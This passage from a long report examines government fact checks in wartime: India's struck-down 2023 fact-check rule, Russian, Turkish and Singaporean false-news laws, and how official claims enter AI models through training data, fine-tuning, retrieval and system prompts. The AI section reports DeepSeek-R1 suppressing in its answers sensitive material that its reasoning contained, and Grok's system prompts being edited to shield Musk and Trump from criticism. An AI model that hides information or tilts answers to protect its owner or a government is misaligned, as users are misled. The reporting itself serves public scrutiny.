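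The researchers think the contradictory stories are more likely to give critics of the war an excuse for not taking a stand than to simply confuse them, because confusion should affect undecided people at least as much as critics. Russians who take a stand against the war can lose friends or a job, or be prosecuted, and they can feel they are betraying their country. Two contradictory stories give a critic a respectable reason not to do it. Many Russians use a stock phrase for this, roughly "it's all complicated, we don't know the whole truth". The political scientist Lisa Wedeen described something similar in wartime Syria, where a flood of claims and counterclaims gave opponents of the government an excuse for doing nothing.

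So a false official fact check may be useful to a government even when its critics don't believe it. Supporters already back the government, and critics who conclude that nobody can know what happened are less likely to protest. This is the study's most important implication but one of its least certain, because the experiment didn't test the alibi explanation. The figures for critics also combine pro-government and anti-government debunkings, so an independent fact-checker's posts may have contributed to the effect.

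The study checked whether critics were just giving safe answers. If people had been censoring themselves, anti-government posts should have raised refusals more than pro-government ones, and support for the ruling party should have risen, but neither happened.

Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argues in *The Truth About Russia's New 'Global Fact-Checking Network'* (2025) that Russia has never aimed to convince the world of its version, only to erode the idea that objective truth exists. The experiment supports part of this, since the debunkings made some people less willing to judge. But the pro-government war post also made a critical story less believable, which is ordinary persuasion, and general trust in the media didn't change. Such trust builds up over years and one post is unlikely to shift it, so the null result is weak evidence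 about people who see "fake" stamps every day. In a separate Russian survey experiment, general warnings about disinformation did lower trust in the media.

The study has other limitations. The participants were younger than the Russian population and far more educated, with 61% having some university education, against about 26% in the 2020 census. Nearly 93% lived in cities. Some may have hidden their views, though random assignment should have spread those people evenly across the groups. The debunkings also showed more "thumbs up" than the stories, which may have helped them slightly. Because the channel was invented and the posts were mostly text, the study didn't measure how much a familiar television host would add.

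### Whether readers trust the state or an independent checker

The experiment offers only a partial answer, because neither set of debunkings came from an openly government-run body. Participants generally found posts that matched their politics more credible, and critics of the government discounted pro-government posts more than supporters discounted anti-government ones. Undecided people rated the two about equally, so the care taken by a real independent fact-checker did not make its posts more credible to them than its imitator's.

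Research elsewhere has found that readers rate professional fact-checkers as more credible than ordinary news outlets that publish fact checks, and that they engage less with a checker they think is politically biased. A fact-checker that hides its government ties, as War on Fakes does, can therefore gain credibility that an openly official unit would not. These studies don't show how an open label such as "Press Information Bureau" affects credibility in wartime. A ministry's name might put off a critic but reassure someone who wants to know whether the airport is open.

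Official accusations of "fake news" can also do damage when they aren't presented as fact checks. Studies have found that politicians' accusations can lower trust in the accused outlet and make its report seem less accurate, though this can fail with people who are unhappy with politics. Warnings about disinformation can also increase public support for restrictions on speech, which suits governments.

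## When a government verdict has legal force

A newspaper can ignore a verdict from PIB Fact Check, as Reuters did in January 2026 when it stood by its story about smartphone source code. Under a rule that India's government issued on 6 April 2023, platforms that carried such a story would have taken a legal risk by ignoring the verdict. Courts stopped the rule before any unit could use it, but they first had to decide how far a government may enforce its own verdicts on claims about itself.

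### From a label to a lawsuit

Platforms such as X, Facebook and YouTube can carry huge numbers of posts because the law generally doesn't hold them responsible for what their users write. In India this protection, known as safe harbour, comes from Section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000. A platform keeps it only if it follows government rules. From 2022, those rules required platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to keep out, among other things, patently false information spread knowingly and intentionally.

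The 2023 amendment added information about "any business of the Central Government" that an official fact check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". A label would then have worked like this:

1. The unit labels a post about the central government fake, false or misleading.
2. The platform has to make reasonable efforts to stop hosting the post.
3. A platform that makes no such effort loses safe harbour.
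4. Anyone with a legal complaint about the post can then pursue the platform as well as the author, and a court decides the case.

The rule set no penalty for the person who wrote the post, but it also gave them no part in the process. It put the pressure on the platform, which earns next to nothing from a single post and could face a court case for keeping it. Deleting the post is therefore the cheaper choice, even if the post is probably true. The comedian Kunal Kamra, who jokes about politics and needs social media to reach his audience, argued that the rule would push companies into self-interested censorship, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays setting up of Fact-check Units*.

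Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and an association of magazines challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. News broadcasters later joined them, but no platform did. Tushar Mehta, the solicitor general, arguing for the government, said that the platforms had themselves asked for an official unit to tell them which posts about the government were true. That doesn't answer Kamra's objection, since a company that wants to stay out of trouble has good reason to welcome an official list of posts to remove.

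### Two readings of one clause

The two judges who heard *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* disagreed in their opinions of 31 January 2024. Justice Gautam Patel wrote that he would strike the amendment down, while Justice Neela Gokhale upheld it.

Much of their disagreement was over the words "knowingly and intentionally", which the older half of the clause uses to describe how someone communicates a falsehood. Gokhale applied those words to the new half too, so the unit's label would matter only if the user knew the post was false and shared it on purpose. On that reading, opinion, satire and criticism were safe.

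Patel held that the word "or" between the two halves made them separate rules and that the label alone was enough. If the user's knowledge mattered, he reasoned, the new half would add nothing to the old one. He also noted that the government's written argument quoted PIB's definition of "fake", which covers content that people spread "intentionally or unintentionally". His reading fits the wording better. It also fits how such units work, because a staff member who compares a post with a ministry's records may learn whether the post is wrong but not what its author knew.

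They also disagreed about what a platform had to do with a flagged post. Gokhale thought the unit would report posts much as any user can, and the platform would then apply its usual policies. Adding a disclaimer instead of deleting the post would count as a reasonable effort. Relying on *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment on online speech, she also held that a platform would lose safe harbour only over content that the constitution already lets the state restrict. Patel thought a platform that kept a flagged post up would lose safe harbour automatically.

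As Gokhale reads it, the rule creates little more than an official complaints desk. But platforms would have decided each case before any judge did, and a cautious company would probably have acted on the harsher reading. Nobody can test this, because no unit ever flagged a post under the rule.

### The arguments for and against

The government mainly argued that citizens' right to free speech includes a right to true and accurate information, which the state has to protect. Mehta compared the state to a legal guardian, though he added that he didn't mean citizens were weak or irresponsible. He also showed the court examples of deepfakes and false reports, and Patel accepted that the problem was serious.

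Patel nevertheless rejected the argument, because India's constitution allows the state to restrict speech only for listed reasons. These include the security of the state, public order, defamation and incitement to crime, but not falsehood. He wrote that it was not the government's business "to keep citizens from falling into error", and that citizens had a duty to keep the government from error.

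This part of Patel's reasoning matters most in wartime because it leaves room for some restrictions on false claims. He thought that a false story calling for insurrection or communal violence might be restricted on grounds of public order. By the same logic, a law against false reports that endanger troops might be justified on grounds of the security of the state. Such a law would need clear guidelines and a narrower definition of falsehood than the 2023 rule, which covered any falsehood about the government, dangerous or not.

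The rule also left "fake", "false" and "misleading" undefined. Gokhale thought their ordinary meanings were clear enough. Patel asked what would happen if the *Financial Times* published statistics on India's performance and the government disagreed with them. He also imagined a foreign report that accused an Indian company of manipulating its share price. If Indian newspapers covered the report and the government called the coverage false, it would be unclear whether the government was denying the allegation or the report's existence.

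Mehta answered this objection in the Supreme Court two years later. When the other side's lawyers asked who staffed the unit, he replied, "When we see it, we know it is fake," according to The Wire. Officials can often tell that a claim is fake, as with the photograph of the wreck at Moga, but they are much less reliable on a story like the one about source code, part of which may have been true.

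"Business of the Central Government" was almost as loose. Mehta said the constitution's lists of central powers and the rules that divide work among ministries defined it. Patel found that the government's own examples of PIB corrections covered policing, defence, health, elections and a remark attributed to a former chief justice.

The objection most relevant to official fact checks is that the government would be judging its own case. Patel noted that the rule did not require the unit to hear the author, disclose its evidence or give reasons. Gokhale answered that officials aren't biased just because the government appoints them, and that only people with access to government records could do the job. She is right about access, but her answer doesn't address the weak procedure. Honest staff can still publish a ministry's denial as a verdict, as PIB did with the story about children's Aadhaar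 numbers.

Gokhale also relied on users being able to complain to the platform, then to an appeals committee, and finally to a court. But these steps were slow. A platform's grievance officer had up to 15 days to settle a complaint, and the committee, whose members the central government appoints, was to aim to decide within another 30 days. Even a user who appealed at once might have waited 45 days, while the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 lasted four. Patel added that the grievance officer would not know why the unit had called the post false, and so would have little to review.

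If a report about the jets India lost on the first night of that fighting had been wrongly deleted, a court could have restored it, but probably not before General Chauhan admitted the losses three weeks later. Appeals eventually protect the author's rights, but too late for readers who need the information at the time.

Patel tested the rule's fairness by asking whether it could apply to a printed newspaper. It could not, so the government could have acted against an article on a newspaper's social media page while the same article remained on sale in print. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Indian newspapers had published death figures that differed from the government's, both in print and online, and Patel asked whether only the online copy would be false. The government's best reply was that false stories spread much faster online. That could justify quicker procedures for online posts, but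 it has no bearing on whether a statement is true.

He also couldn't see why only the central government deserved this protection. False stories also hurt India's 28 states, the State Bank of India and film actors, but the rule gave none of them a fact-checking unit. He thought the central government needed the help least, because it already had the loudest voice in the country.

The last dispute was about timing. Kamra and the other petitioners feared a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful criticism for fear of the consequences. Gokhale considered this premature because the unit did not exist yet and anyone it wronged could go to court. Patel replied that a chilling effect is by nature about the future, so a court that waited for proof would act too late. Patel's argument is stronger, because people who decide not to publish something leave no case for a court to examine.

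Patel thought the government could contradict its critics as strongly as it liked, but he would not allow a penalty for disagreeing with its fact checks. He treated PIB's existing corrections as the less restrictive alternative that made the new rule unnecessary.

### The stay, the third judge and the appeal

Because the judges had split, the Bombay High Court sent the case to a third judge, Justice Atul Chandurkar, who recounts the next steps in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024). When the hearings ended in September 2023, Mehta had promised that the government would not set up the unit until the court gave judgment. The petitioners asked Chandurkar to extend the promise until he had ruled, but he refused on 11 March 2024.

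The government formally named its unit on 20 March. Kamra and the Editors Guild had turned to the Supreme Court within hours of that, according to Newslaundry's *‘Impact on free speech to be analysed’* (2024). The Supreme Court suspended the unit the next day, pending the High Court's final decision, so the unit had its legal powers for about a day. The Court gave no view on who was right, but said the case raised a serious constitutional question about free speech.

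Chandurkar sided with Patel on 20 September 2024. He agreed that the wording was vague, that the new clause applied regardless of the user's knowledge or intention, and that the rule went beyond the act that was supposed to authorise it. According to Gupta (2024), who compares the three opinions in *Judgment Matrix*, Chandurkar answered the government's main argument by saying that enforcing a "right to truth" exceeds what the constitution permits. Six days later the Bombay High Court adopted his conclusions in a formal order, by two judges to one.

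A critic of the rule writing on Verfassungsblog (2024), a site for constitutional lawyers, agreed with the result but thought the court had looked too narrowly at the government's power to decide what is false.

The government appealed 400 days late. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court excused the delay and gave the other side four weeks to reply, according to Free Press Journal's *SC To Examine Centre's Appeal*. The court issued notice, agreeing to hear the case, and assigned it to three judges. Mehta asked the court to suspend the Bombay ruling in the meantime, but Chief Justice Surya Kant answered, "No, not at this stage," Bawa (2026) reports in *'Important Issue'*. The ruling therefore stays in force, and India's government has no fact-checking unit whose labels bind platforms.

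The chief justice's remarks suggest that the court may be sympathetic to part of the government's case. He said that fake news could damage institutions, that it had not spared even the army and police, and that clear guidelines were needed. Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023* adds that he wanted any rules to contain clearly defined safeguards. A rule that defined its terms and required reasons and a hearing would meet several of Patel's objections, but not his view that falsehood alone is no ground for restricting speech. Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023* lists the case as pending, in an entry last updated on the day the chief justice made his remarks.

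### What officials can still remove

Even if the government loses, it has other ways to get posts taken down. Section 69A of the same act lets it block content on grounds such as national security, provided it gives written reasons and follows a set procedure. Section 79(3)(b) lets officials notify a platform that a post is unlawful, and the platform risks losing its safe harbour if it doesn't remove the post. Officials now use this power against posts on Meta's platforms and X with little transparency, according to *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026).

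One of the lawyers opposing the government told the Supreme Court that rules from 2025 had made the fact-checking unit redundant. He offered this as a reason to dismiss the appeal, but it also means a win for the petitioners would change less than it appears to. In May 2025, with the Bombay ruling in force, the government still had The Wire's whole website blocked over one article about a Rafale fighter jet.

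Kamra is also challenging Sahyog, a government portal for takedown notices. In July 2026 the Bombay High Court gave the government until the 29th to respond (Deccan Chronicle, *Bombay HC Seeks Centre's Reply on Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal*, 2026). On 11 September it adjourned the case without setting a new date (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*, 2026).

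### A fact check in the Delhi High Court

A PIB verdict can also gain legal force if a judge accepts it as evidence. In June 2026, news outlets and social media users reported that Indian judges and government ministers had travelled to London for a badminton tournament for judges and lawyers on 7 June. On 10 June, PIB Fact Check called the claims about two ministers entirely false and said the circulating pictures showed an event at a Delhi stadium in November 2025. The law ministry issued a similar denial the next day. The Badminton Association of India then asked the Delhi High Court to have the coverage removed.

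Justice Tejas Karia of the Delhi High Court granted the request on 19 June in *Badminton Association of India v Union of India* (2026). He wrote that the story of judges and ministers travelling at public expense appeared to be "entirely false and fabricated based on the PIB Fact Check exercise". The fact check was his main stated ground for finding the story false, and the only confirmation he mentioned in that passage was what Mehta, the government's lawyer, had told him.

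PIB's verdict could support only part of that finding. Anyone could compare the pictures with coverage of the Delhi event, and it is easy to check where two ministers were. But the verdict, as the order summarises it, did not cover how many judges had gone to London. On that point the court had the law ministry's denial of a report that 75 had gone, and Mehta's statement that, according to the government's information, only two had gone, in a personal capacity. The order mentions no list of participants, though the organisers presumably had one. PIB, the law ministry and the solicitor general all speak for the government, so their agreement adds little to what any one of them said.

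The order records no lawyer for any of the publishers. It covered two YouTube broadcasts, three posts on X and articles in ThePrint, *National Herald* and *The Tribune*. According to Jha's *Effort to malign CJI and judiciary*, the politician Priyanka Chaturvedi wrote one of the posts. Judging by its headline, the *National Herald* article also raised broader questions about judges' foreign travel, which can't be answered from an old photograph.

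The judge told the government to direct platforms to remove the material, along with any "substantially similar" versions, within 24 hours. Platforms also had to hand over the uploaders' names, addresses, bank details and internet records. The order barred members of the public from sharing the material. These consequences are heavier than any in the 2023 rule, which did not require platforms to identify users.

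Some differences favour the order. A judge made the decision, gave reasons, and set a date in July to check compliance. The story may also have been as false as he thought. But a court is supposed to improve on a government's word by hearing the other side, and this one relied on that word before the other side had spoken. The court also had some interest in the matter, since the coverage was about judges. Patel had warned that nobody should treat a PIB verdict as beyond challenge.

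### Prison terms and correction notices

Russia's law goes much further than India's did because it punishes the speaker. On 4 March 2022, eight days after the invasion of Ukraine began, Russia made it a crime to spread knowingly false information about its armed forces, with up to 15 years in prison if the consequences are grave. The media regulator had already told news outlets to use only official Russian sources when reporting on the war. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a YouTube broadcast in which he questioned the official account of the Bucha killings.

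The word "knowingly" is meant to protect people who make honest mistakes, but it protects very few of them if a court accepts the defence ministry's account as true and judges every other claim against it. The speaker has usually heard the official denial, so the court can treat contradicting it as a deliberate lie. Yashin, for example, went to prison over killings that the UN documented, and the state's evidence against him was ultimately its own denial.

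The European Court of Human Rights ruled on these prosecutions in *Novaya Gazeta and Others v. Russia* on 11 February 2025. The case combined more than 150 applications from news organisations and individuals, and the court found that Russia had violated their freedom of expression. The judges described a systematic effort to suppress dissent about the war and criticised Russian courts for judging truth by the official account. The ruling has had little practical effect because Russia left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, in March 2022 and refuses to carry out judgments issued since then. The court can rule only on events up to September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

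Turkey's parliament passed a narrower law in October 2022. It sets a prison term of one to three years for publicly spreading false information about national security, public order or public health, if the person's sole aim is to cause fear or panic and the act could disturb the peace. Prosecutors must prove a motive and a risk of harm, neither of which India's rule required. Before the vote, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that the law would encourage self-censorship. Turkey's Constitutional Court upheld it in 2023.

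In the same year as the law, the Turkish president's communications office opened a centre that publishes verdicts on false news. Its labels have no legal force of their own, but a journalist whose story the centre calls false knows that prosecutors can investigate the same story, and may still be worried by the label.

Singapore comes closest to giving a fact check direct legal force. Under its Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019, a minister who considers a statement false, and thinks it in the public interest to act, can order the author or the platform to attach a correction notice. The notice says that the statement is false and links to the government's account. The original usually stays up, so readers can compare it with that account, but a minister can also order its removal. An individual who disobeys an order faces a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars,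 up to a year in prison, or both.

An author who objects must first ask the minister to withdraw the order and can then go to the High Court. In early 2020, one High Court judge put the burden of proof on the government and another put it on the author. The Court of Appeal settled the question in 2021 by placing the burden on the person who challenges the order.

Who bears the burden of proof determines the result whenever the evidence is inconclusive. For example, PIB denied a report that India's IT ministry had told other ministries not to use certain AI models. The ministry will struggle if it has to prove such a report false, but an author who has to prove it true will need a document that only the ministry would hold. An author reporting a military loss has the same problem, because the army controls the wreckage and the records. When the burden is on the author, the government wins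 the cases that nobody can resolve, which are common in war.

| Law | Who first decides that a claim is false | Main consequence | Who can contest it, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2023 rule (struck down) | Government fact-checking unit | Platform risks losing safe harbour | User through the platform, an appeals committee and the courts |
| Russia, 2022 | Prosecutors and courts, by the official account | Up to 15 years in prison | Defendant, at trial |
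| Turkey, 2022 | Prosecutors and courts | One to three years in prison | Defendant, at trial |
| Singapore, 2019 | A minister | Correction notice or removal | Author, before the minister and then the High Court |

A right to a trial protects an author only as far as the court is independent. Turkey's and Russia's laws involve a judge from the start, yet an author in Russia may go to prison. Singapore's law lets a minister act first, but the author gets a notice under the post.

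### What human-rights bodies ask of states at war

International standards are stricter than any of these laws. In a joint declaration of March 2017, the free-expression experts of the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to abolish general bans on "false news", which they considered too vague to be compatible with freedom of expression. They also asked officials not to make or spread statements that they know, or reasonably should know, to be false. This applies to every denial that a ministry issues without checking.

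In a May 2022 comment on the war in Ukraine, the same four offices argued that access to varied, independent reporting was a better answer to disinformation than banning outlets. They raised concerns about Russia's own censorship and about the European Union's ban on the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. Their objection to the EU ban is open to dispute, because RT and Sputnik are instruments of a government at war and not independent media. But blocking enemy outlets also removes a source that citizens could use to check their own government's claims, even if that source is often wrong.

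Irene Khan, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, wrote a report on disinformation in armed conflict later that year. She argued that people caught up in a war need reliable information to stay safe, and that states should keep the internet running, protect journalists and not use disinformation laws to silence critics. Ethiopia's blackout in Tigray went against her call to keep the internet running, and the block on The Wire's website is hard to reconcile with her position on silencing critics.

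Declarations and reports like these are not legally binding, but the treaty they draw on, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, binds its members. India, Pakistan, Russia, Turkey, Ethiopia and Bahrain are members, while Singapore is not. The treaty allows a state to restrict speech for national security only through a law that people can understand, and only as far as necessary.

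## How official claims enter an AI model's answers

Platforms have also chosen to enforce official statements. During the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube banned medical misinformation that contradicted local health authorities or the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, told CNN that anything against WHO recommendations would break the rules, according to the fact-checking site Gigafact.

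On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization posted a "fact check" on Twitter that read "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". The agency said the droplets carrying the virus were too heavy to hang in the air. The Washington Examiner's *World Health Organization insists coronavirus not an airborne disease* compared the post with a US study from the same month that had found spread through fine airborne particles plausible. The web page of the agency's scientific brief, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), now has a note that a new version appeared on 9 July "based on updated scientific evidence". In the new version, the agency accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms.

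For those 103 days, someone who said on YouTube that the virus was airborne was contradicting the WHO but closer to the truth. YouTube may well have left such videos alone, because it banned only content that posed a serious risk of egregious harm. But a platform that judges posts by whether they agree with an authority copies the authority's mistakes, and it usually corrects them later than the authority does. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* acknowledges that rule changes may lag behind new guidance. The current version refers only to local health authorities and no longer to the WHO.

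Some AI developers and governments write similar rules for AI models. A model can also absorb official claims without any such rule.

### Training data

State media are easy to collect because, unlike many newspapers, they rarely charge readers. One dataset of state media, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), holds 118 million articles. The best evidence that state media change what models write is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in *Nature*.

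The researchers first collected Chinese text known to be state-shaped: 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. More than 3.1 million of its roughly 189 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

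Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on sites where readers would not recognise the text as official and a filter that blocks state outlets by web address would not remove it.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what their models had memorised. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media and asked it to continue. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. These tests date from 2023 and 2024, and Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete the phrases at substantially higher rates.

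The third study tested cause and effect by further training Llama 2, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text, on scripted Chinese news. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Unscripted state news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but smaller effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country.

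Next the researchers put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, picked GPT-3.5's Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. When an AI model judged the answers instead, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, and the pattern held for questions that real users had asked. The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government compared with their answers in English.

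Each result has other possible explanations, as Waight and colleagues accept. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably, and companies don't train their models the way the researchers trained Llama. The third study is the most convincing because it changed the training text and measured the result. But all six measured how favourable an answer was, or how much state text a dataset or model contained. None tested whether a model repeats a particular false denial, so the evidence about wartime claims is indirect.

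A developer can't simply delete a retracted claim from a finished model. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing the influence of specific training data is hard without damaging the model. Leaving the text out before training is easier. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda, partly with the Latvian media regulator's list of blocked websites. They had good reason, since the pro-Kremlin Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently written more for AI models than for people. But relying on such a list lets one government decide which other government's text a model learns from. If Russian state text spreads the way the Chinese text did, blocking websites will also miss most of the copies.

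### Later training

In later training, the people or models that rate answers often compare them in pairs. If their instructions treat the defence ministry's casualty figure as correct, answers that give that figure will tend to win, and the model can learn to state it as fact without a source.

China regulates this stage most openly. Its Interim Measures of 2023 govern public AI services, and a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 security risks and applies them to training data, users' questions and models' answers. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, it is recommended but not legally binding. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that a draft of an earlier version would have blacklisted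 any source of training text with more than 5% illegal or inappropriate content.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes an audit by Pan and Xu, who put 145 political questions to nine models and attributed the difference between Chinese and other models to the 2023 rules and their enforcement. Another team found that the censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, is in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as well as in a filter on the company's servers. A user who downloads the model and runs it at home therefore still gets the censorship.

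An AI model can withhold information without refusing to answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1 through the company's own interface, found few outright refusals. But the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning sometimes contained sensitive material that the answer left out. This happened most with questions that mentioned the Chinese government or contained calls to action. A user who reads only the answer can't tell that anything is missing.

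A refusal can also come from general caution about politics. To separate that caution from reluctance to criticize China, *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models went along with harmless claims and with 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. For ten of the models, the two rates differed by less than ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 went along with the critical claims more often (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%), so its refusals were not about China. *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of the low scores of two Chinese developers to political censorship.

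### Retrieval

Search software tends to favour pages that share words with the question, which helps official denials because they usually repeat the claim they deny. In some tests, models also prefer government sources among the documents they are given. An operator can go further and limit the search to an approved list of sources.

Retrieval lets a correction reach an AI model's answers without new training. Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has tested how well this works by putting neutral questions about false claims to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing a fact check, then asking again afterwards. Full Fact found that every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window corrected itself once the article was out. But two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the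 Artemis II Moon mission, and Grok still described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as genuine.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces rather than the products most people use. Google added that the models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. The consumer versions may therefore correct themselves more reliably than the trial suggests.

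An assistant limited to an approved list of sources gets a correction only if a listed source publishes it. Bahrain's government first acknowledged, in a reply to Reuters, that a Patriot missile was involved in the Mahazza explosion. An assistant limited to Bahraini government websites could have kept attributing the explosion to an Iranian drone alone long after newspapers reported the change.

### System prompts

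Elon Musk's AI company xAI publishes the system prompts of its chatbot Grok, so outsiders can see what it tells the model about sources.

In February 2025 users noticed that xAI's chatbot Grok had an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". An xAI cofounder confirmed it and blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. The company removed the line as soon as users complained. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the line was among Grok's search instructions, so it affected which documents the model used. Trump was already president, so one employee had briefly shielded a head of government from criticism in a widely used chatbot's answers.

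In May 2025 xAI told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July xAI told the model to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The May instruction was sensible if it made Grok weigh the evidence. The July instruction told Grok to distrust viewpoints because of who published them, which is as mistaken as trusting them for that reason.

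The *New York Times* tested the effect of such edits by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. A version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The test shows that a few sentences can change a model's answers within days, but it can't isolate the effect of the lines about sources, because the prompts changed several things at once, including an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers.

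Publishing the prompts helped users catch the February change, but it isn't a complete safeguard. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that when xAI explained why Grok had posted antisemitic remarks that July, it quoted a line of the prompt that had never appeared in the published versions. He suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically. The company also has a stake in some of its instructions. Willison (2025) recorded that on 15 July xAI told Grok that for questions about Grok itself, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted".

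### Assistants that governments build

A government can also run the assistant itself. On 28 January 2025, Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, launched AIFA, a chatbot that checks claims for the public through WhatsApp and the regulator's fact-checking portal, Sebenarnya.my. According to Bernama's *Sebenarnya.my Chatbot AIFA Launched To Combat Fake News* (2025), it works in Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil and offers information "verified by the relevant authorities". The Star's *MCMC AI fact-checker gets 57,000 queries since Jan launch* (2025) reports that it received 57,782 queries within a month.

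AIFA draws on official government sources such as the portal, according to Free Malaysia Today (2025). It therefore works much like PIB Fact Check and has the same weakness, though it replies faster. If someone asks whether a ministry has covered something up, AIFA can only repeat what the ministry has said, or tell the user that it has no answer and suggest other sources.

Radzi Razak, of the Malaysian press group Gerakan Media Merdeka, warned that the government could program a chatbot like Aifa to play down certain issues or to label legitimate criticism fake. The president of the National Union of Journalists asked for oversight by a body free of government influence. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots risk bias, censorship, say journalists* (2025) quotes both. The Centre for Independent Journalism wanted the government to define "disinformation" first, according to Free Malaysia Today's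 *CIJ wants 'disinformation' to be clearly defined for Aifa chatbot* (2025). They were concerned about who controls the chatbot, and none of them pointed to a wrong answer, since it had only just started. The same regulator asked platforms to take down 19,546 items in 2024 that it considered fake or fraudulent, and the platforms removed 17,245 of them.

The regulator also decides which sources AIFA can use, and says it will keep adding more, according to Malaysiakini's *MCMC to enhance AI fact-check chatbot with new data for better accuracy*. A government assistant can get simple facts wrong if officials don't keep its data current. In August 2026, SoyaCincau's *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but there are still issues* found that another Malaysian government chatbot lacked information about the government's own diesel subsidy. It also gave the wrong name for the chief minister of Negeri Sembilan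 soon after that state's election.

### Government purchasing rules

Governments are large customers, so companies that want to sell them AI models have reason to build in the behaviour they ask for. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo of 11 December that applies the order, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the principles to their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirement on to its contracting staff in May.

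The memo requires models to be truthful and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". It does not require them to agree with officials. A model that followed these rules would have handled the first days after the Minab school strike better than the president did. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, but it encourages agencies to apply it to them too.

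Enforcement is more troubling because an agency can be both the subject of an answer and the judge of whether that answer was truthful. Agency staff report answers that they think break the principles, and a vendor that refuses to correct a problem can lose its contract. A cautious vendor may therefore soften what its model writes about the government, much as a cautious platform might have deleted flagged posts under India's 2023 rule. If the vendor sells the same model to the public, the change could also reach ordinary users. These effects are possible but have not been documented.

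The memo also lets agencies ask vendors for their system prompts, particularly any instructions on handling contradictory information, and for any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. These are the right questions, but the answers go to the agency, not the public. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

Stricter contract terms may follow. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, published a draft clause under which the government would assess whether a system complied and could suspend it, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). A revised version in June loosened some duties but tightened the one on unbiased AI, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The clause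 was still a proposal on 3 August, when an association of contractors submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

### Who can see, correct and change an official claim

| Route | Can the user see that the claim is official? | How fast does a retraction reach the answer? | Who can change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
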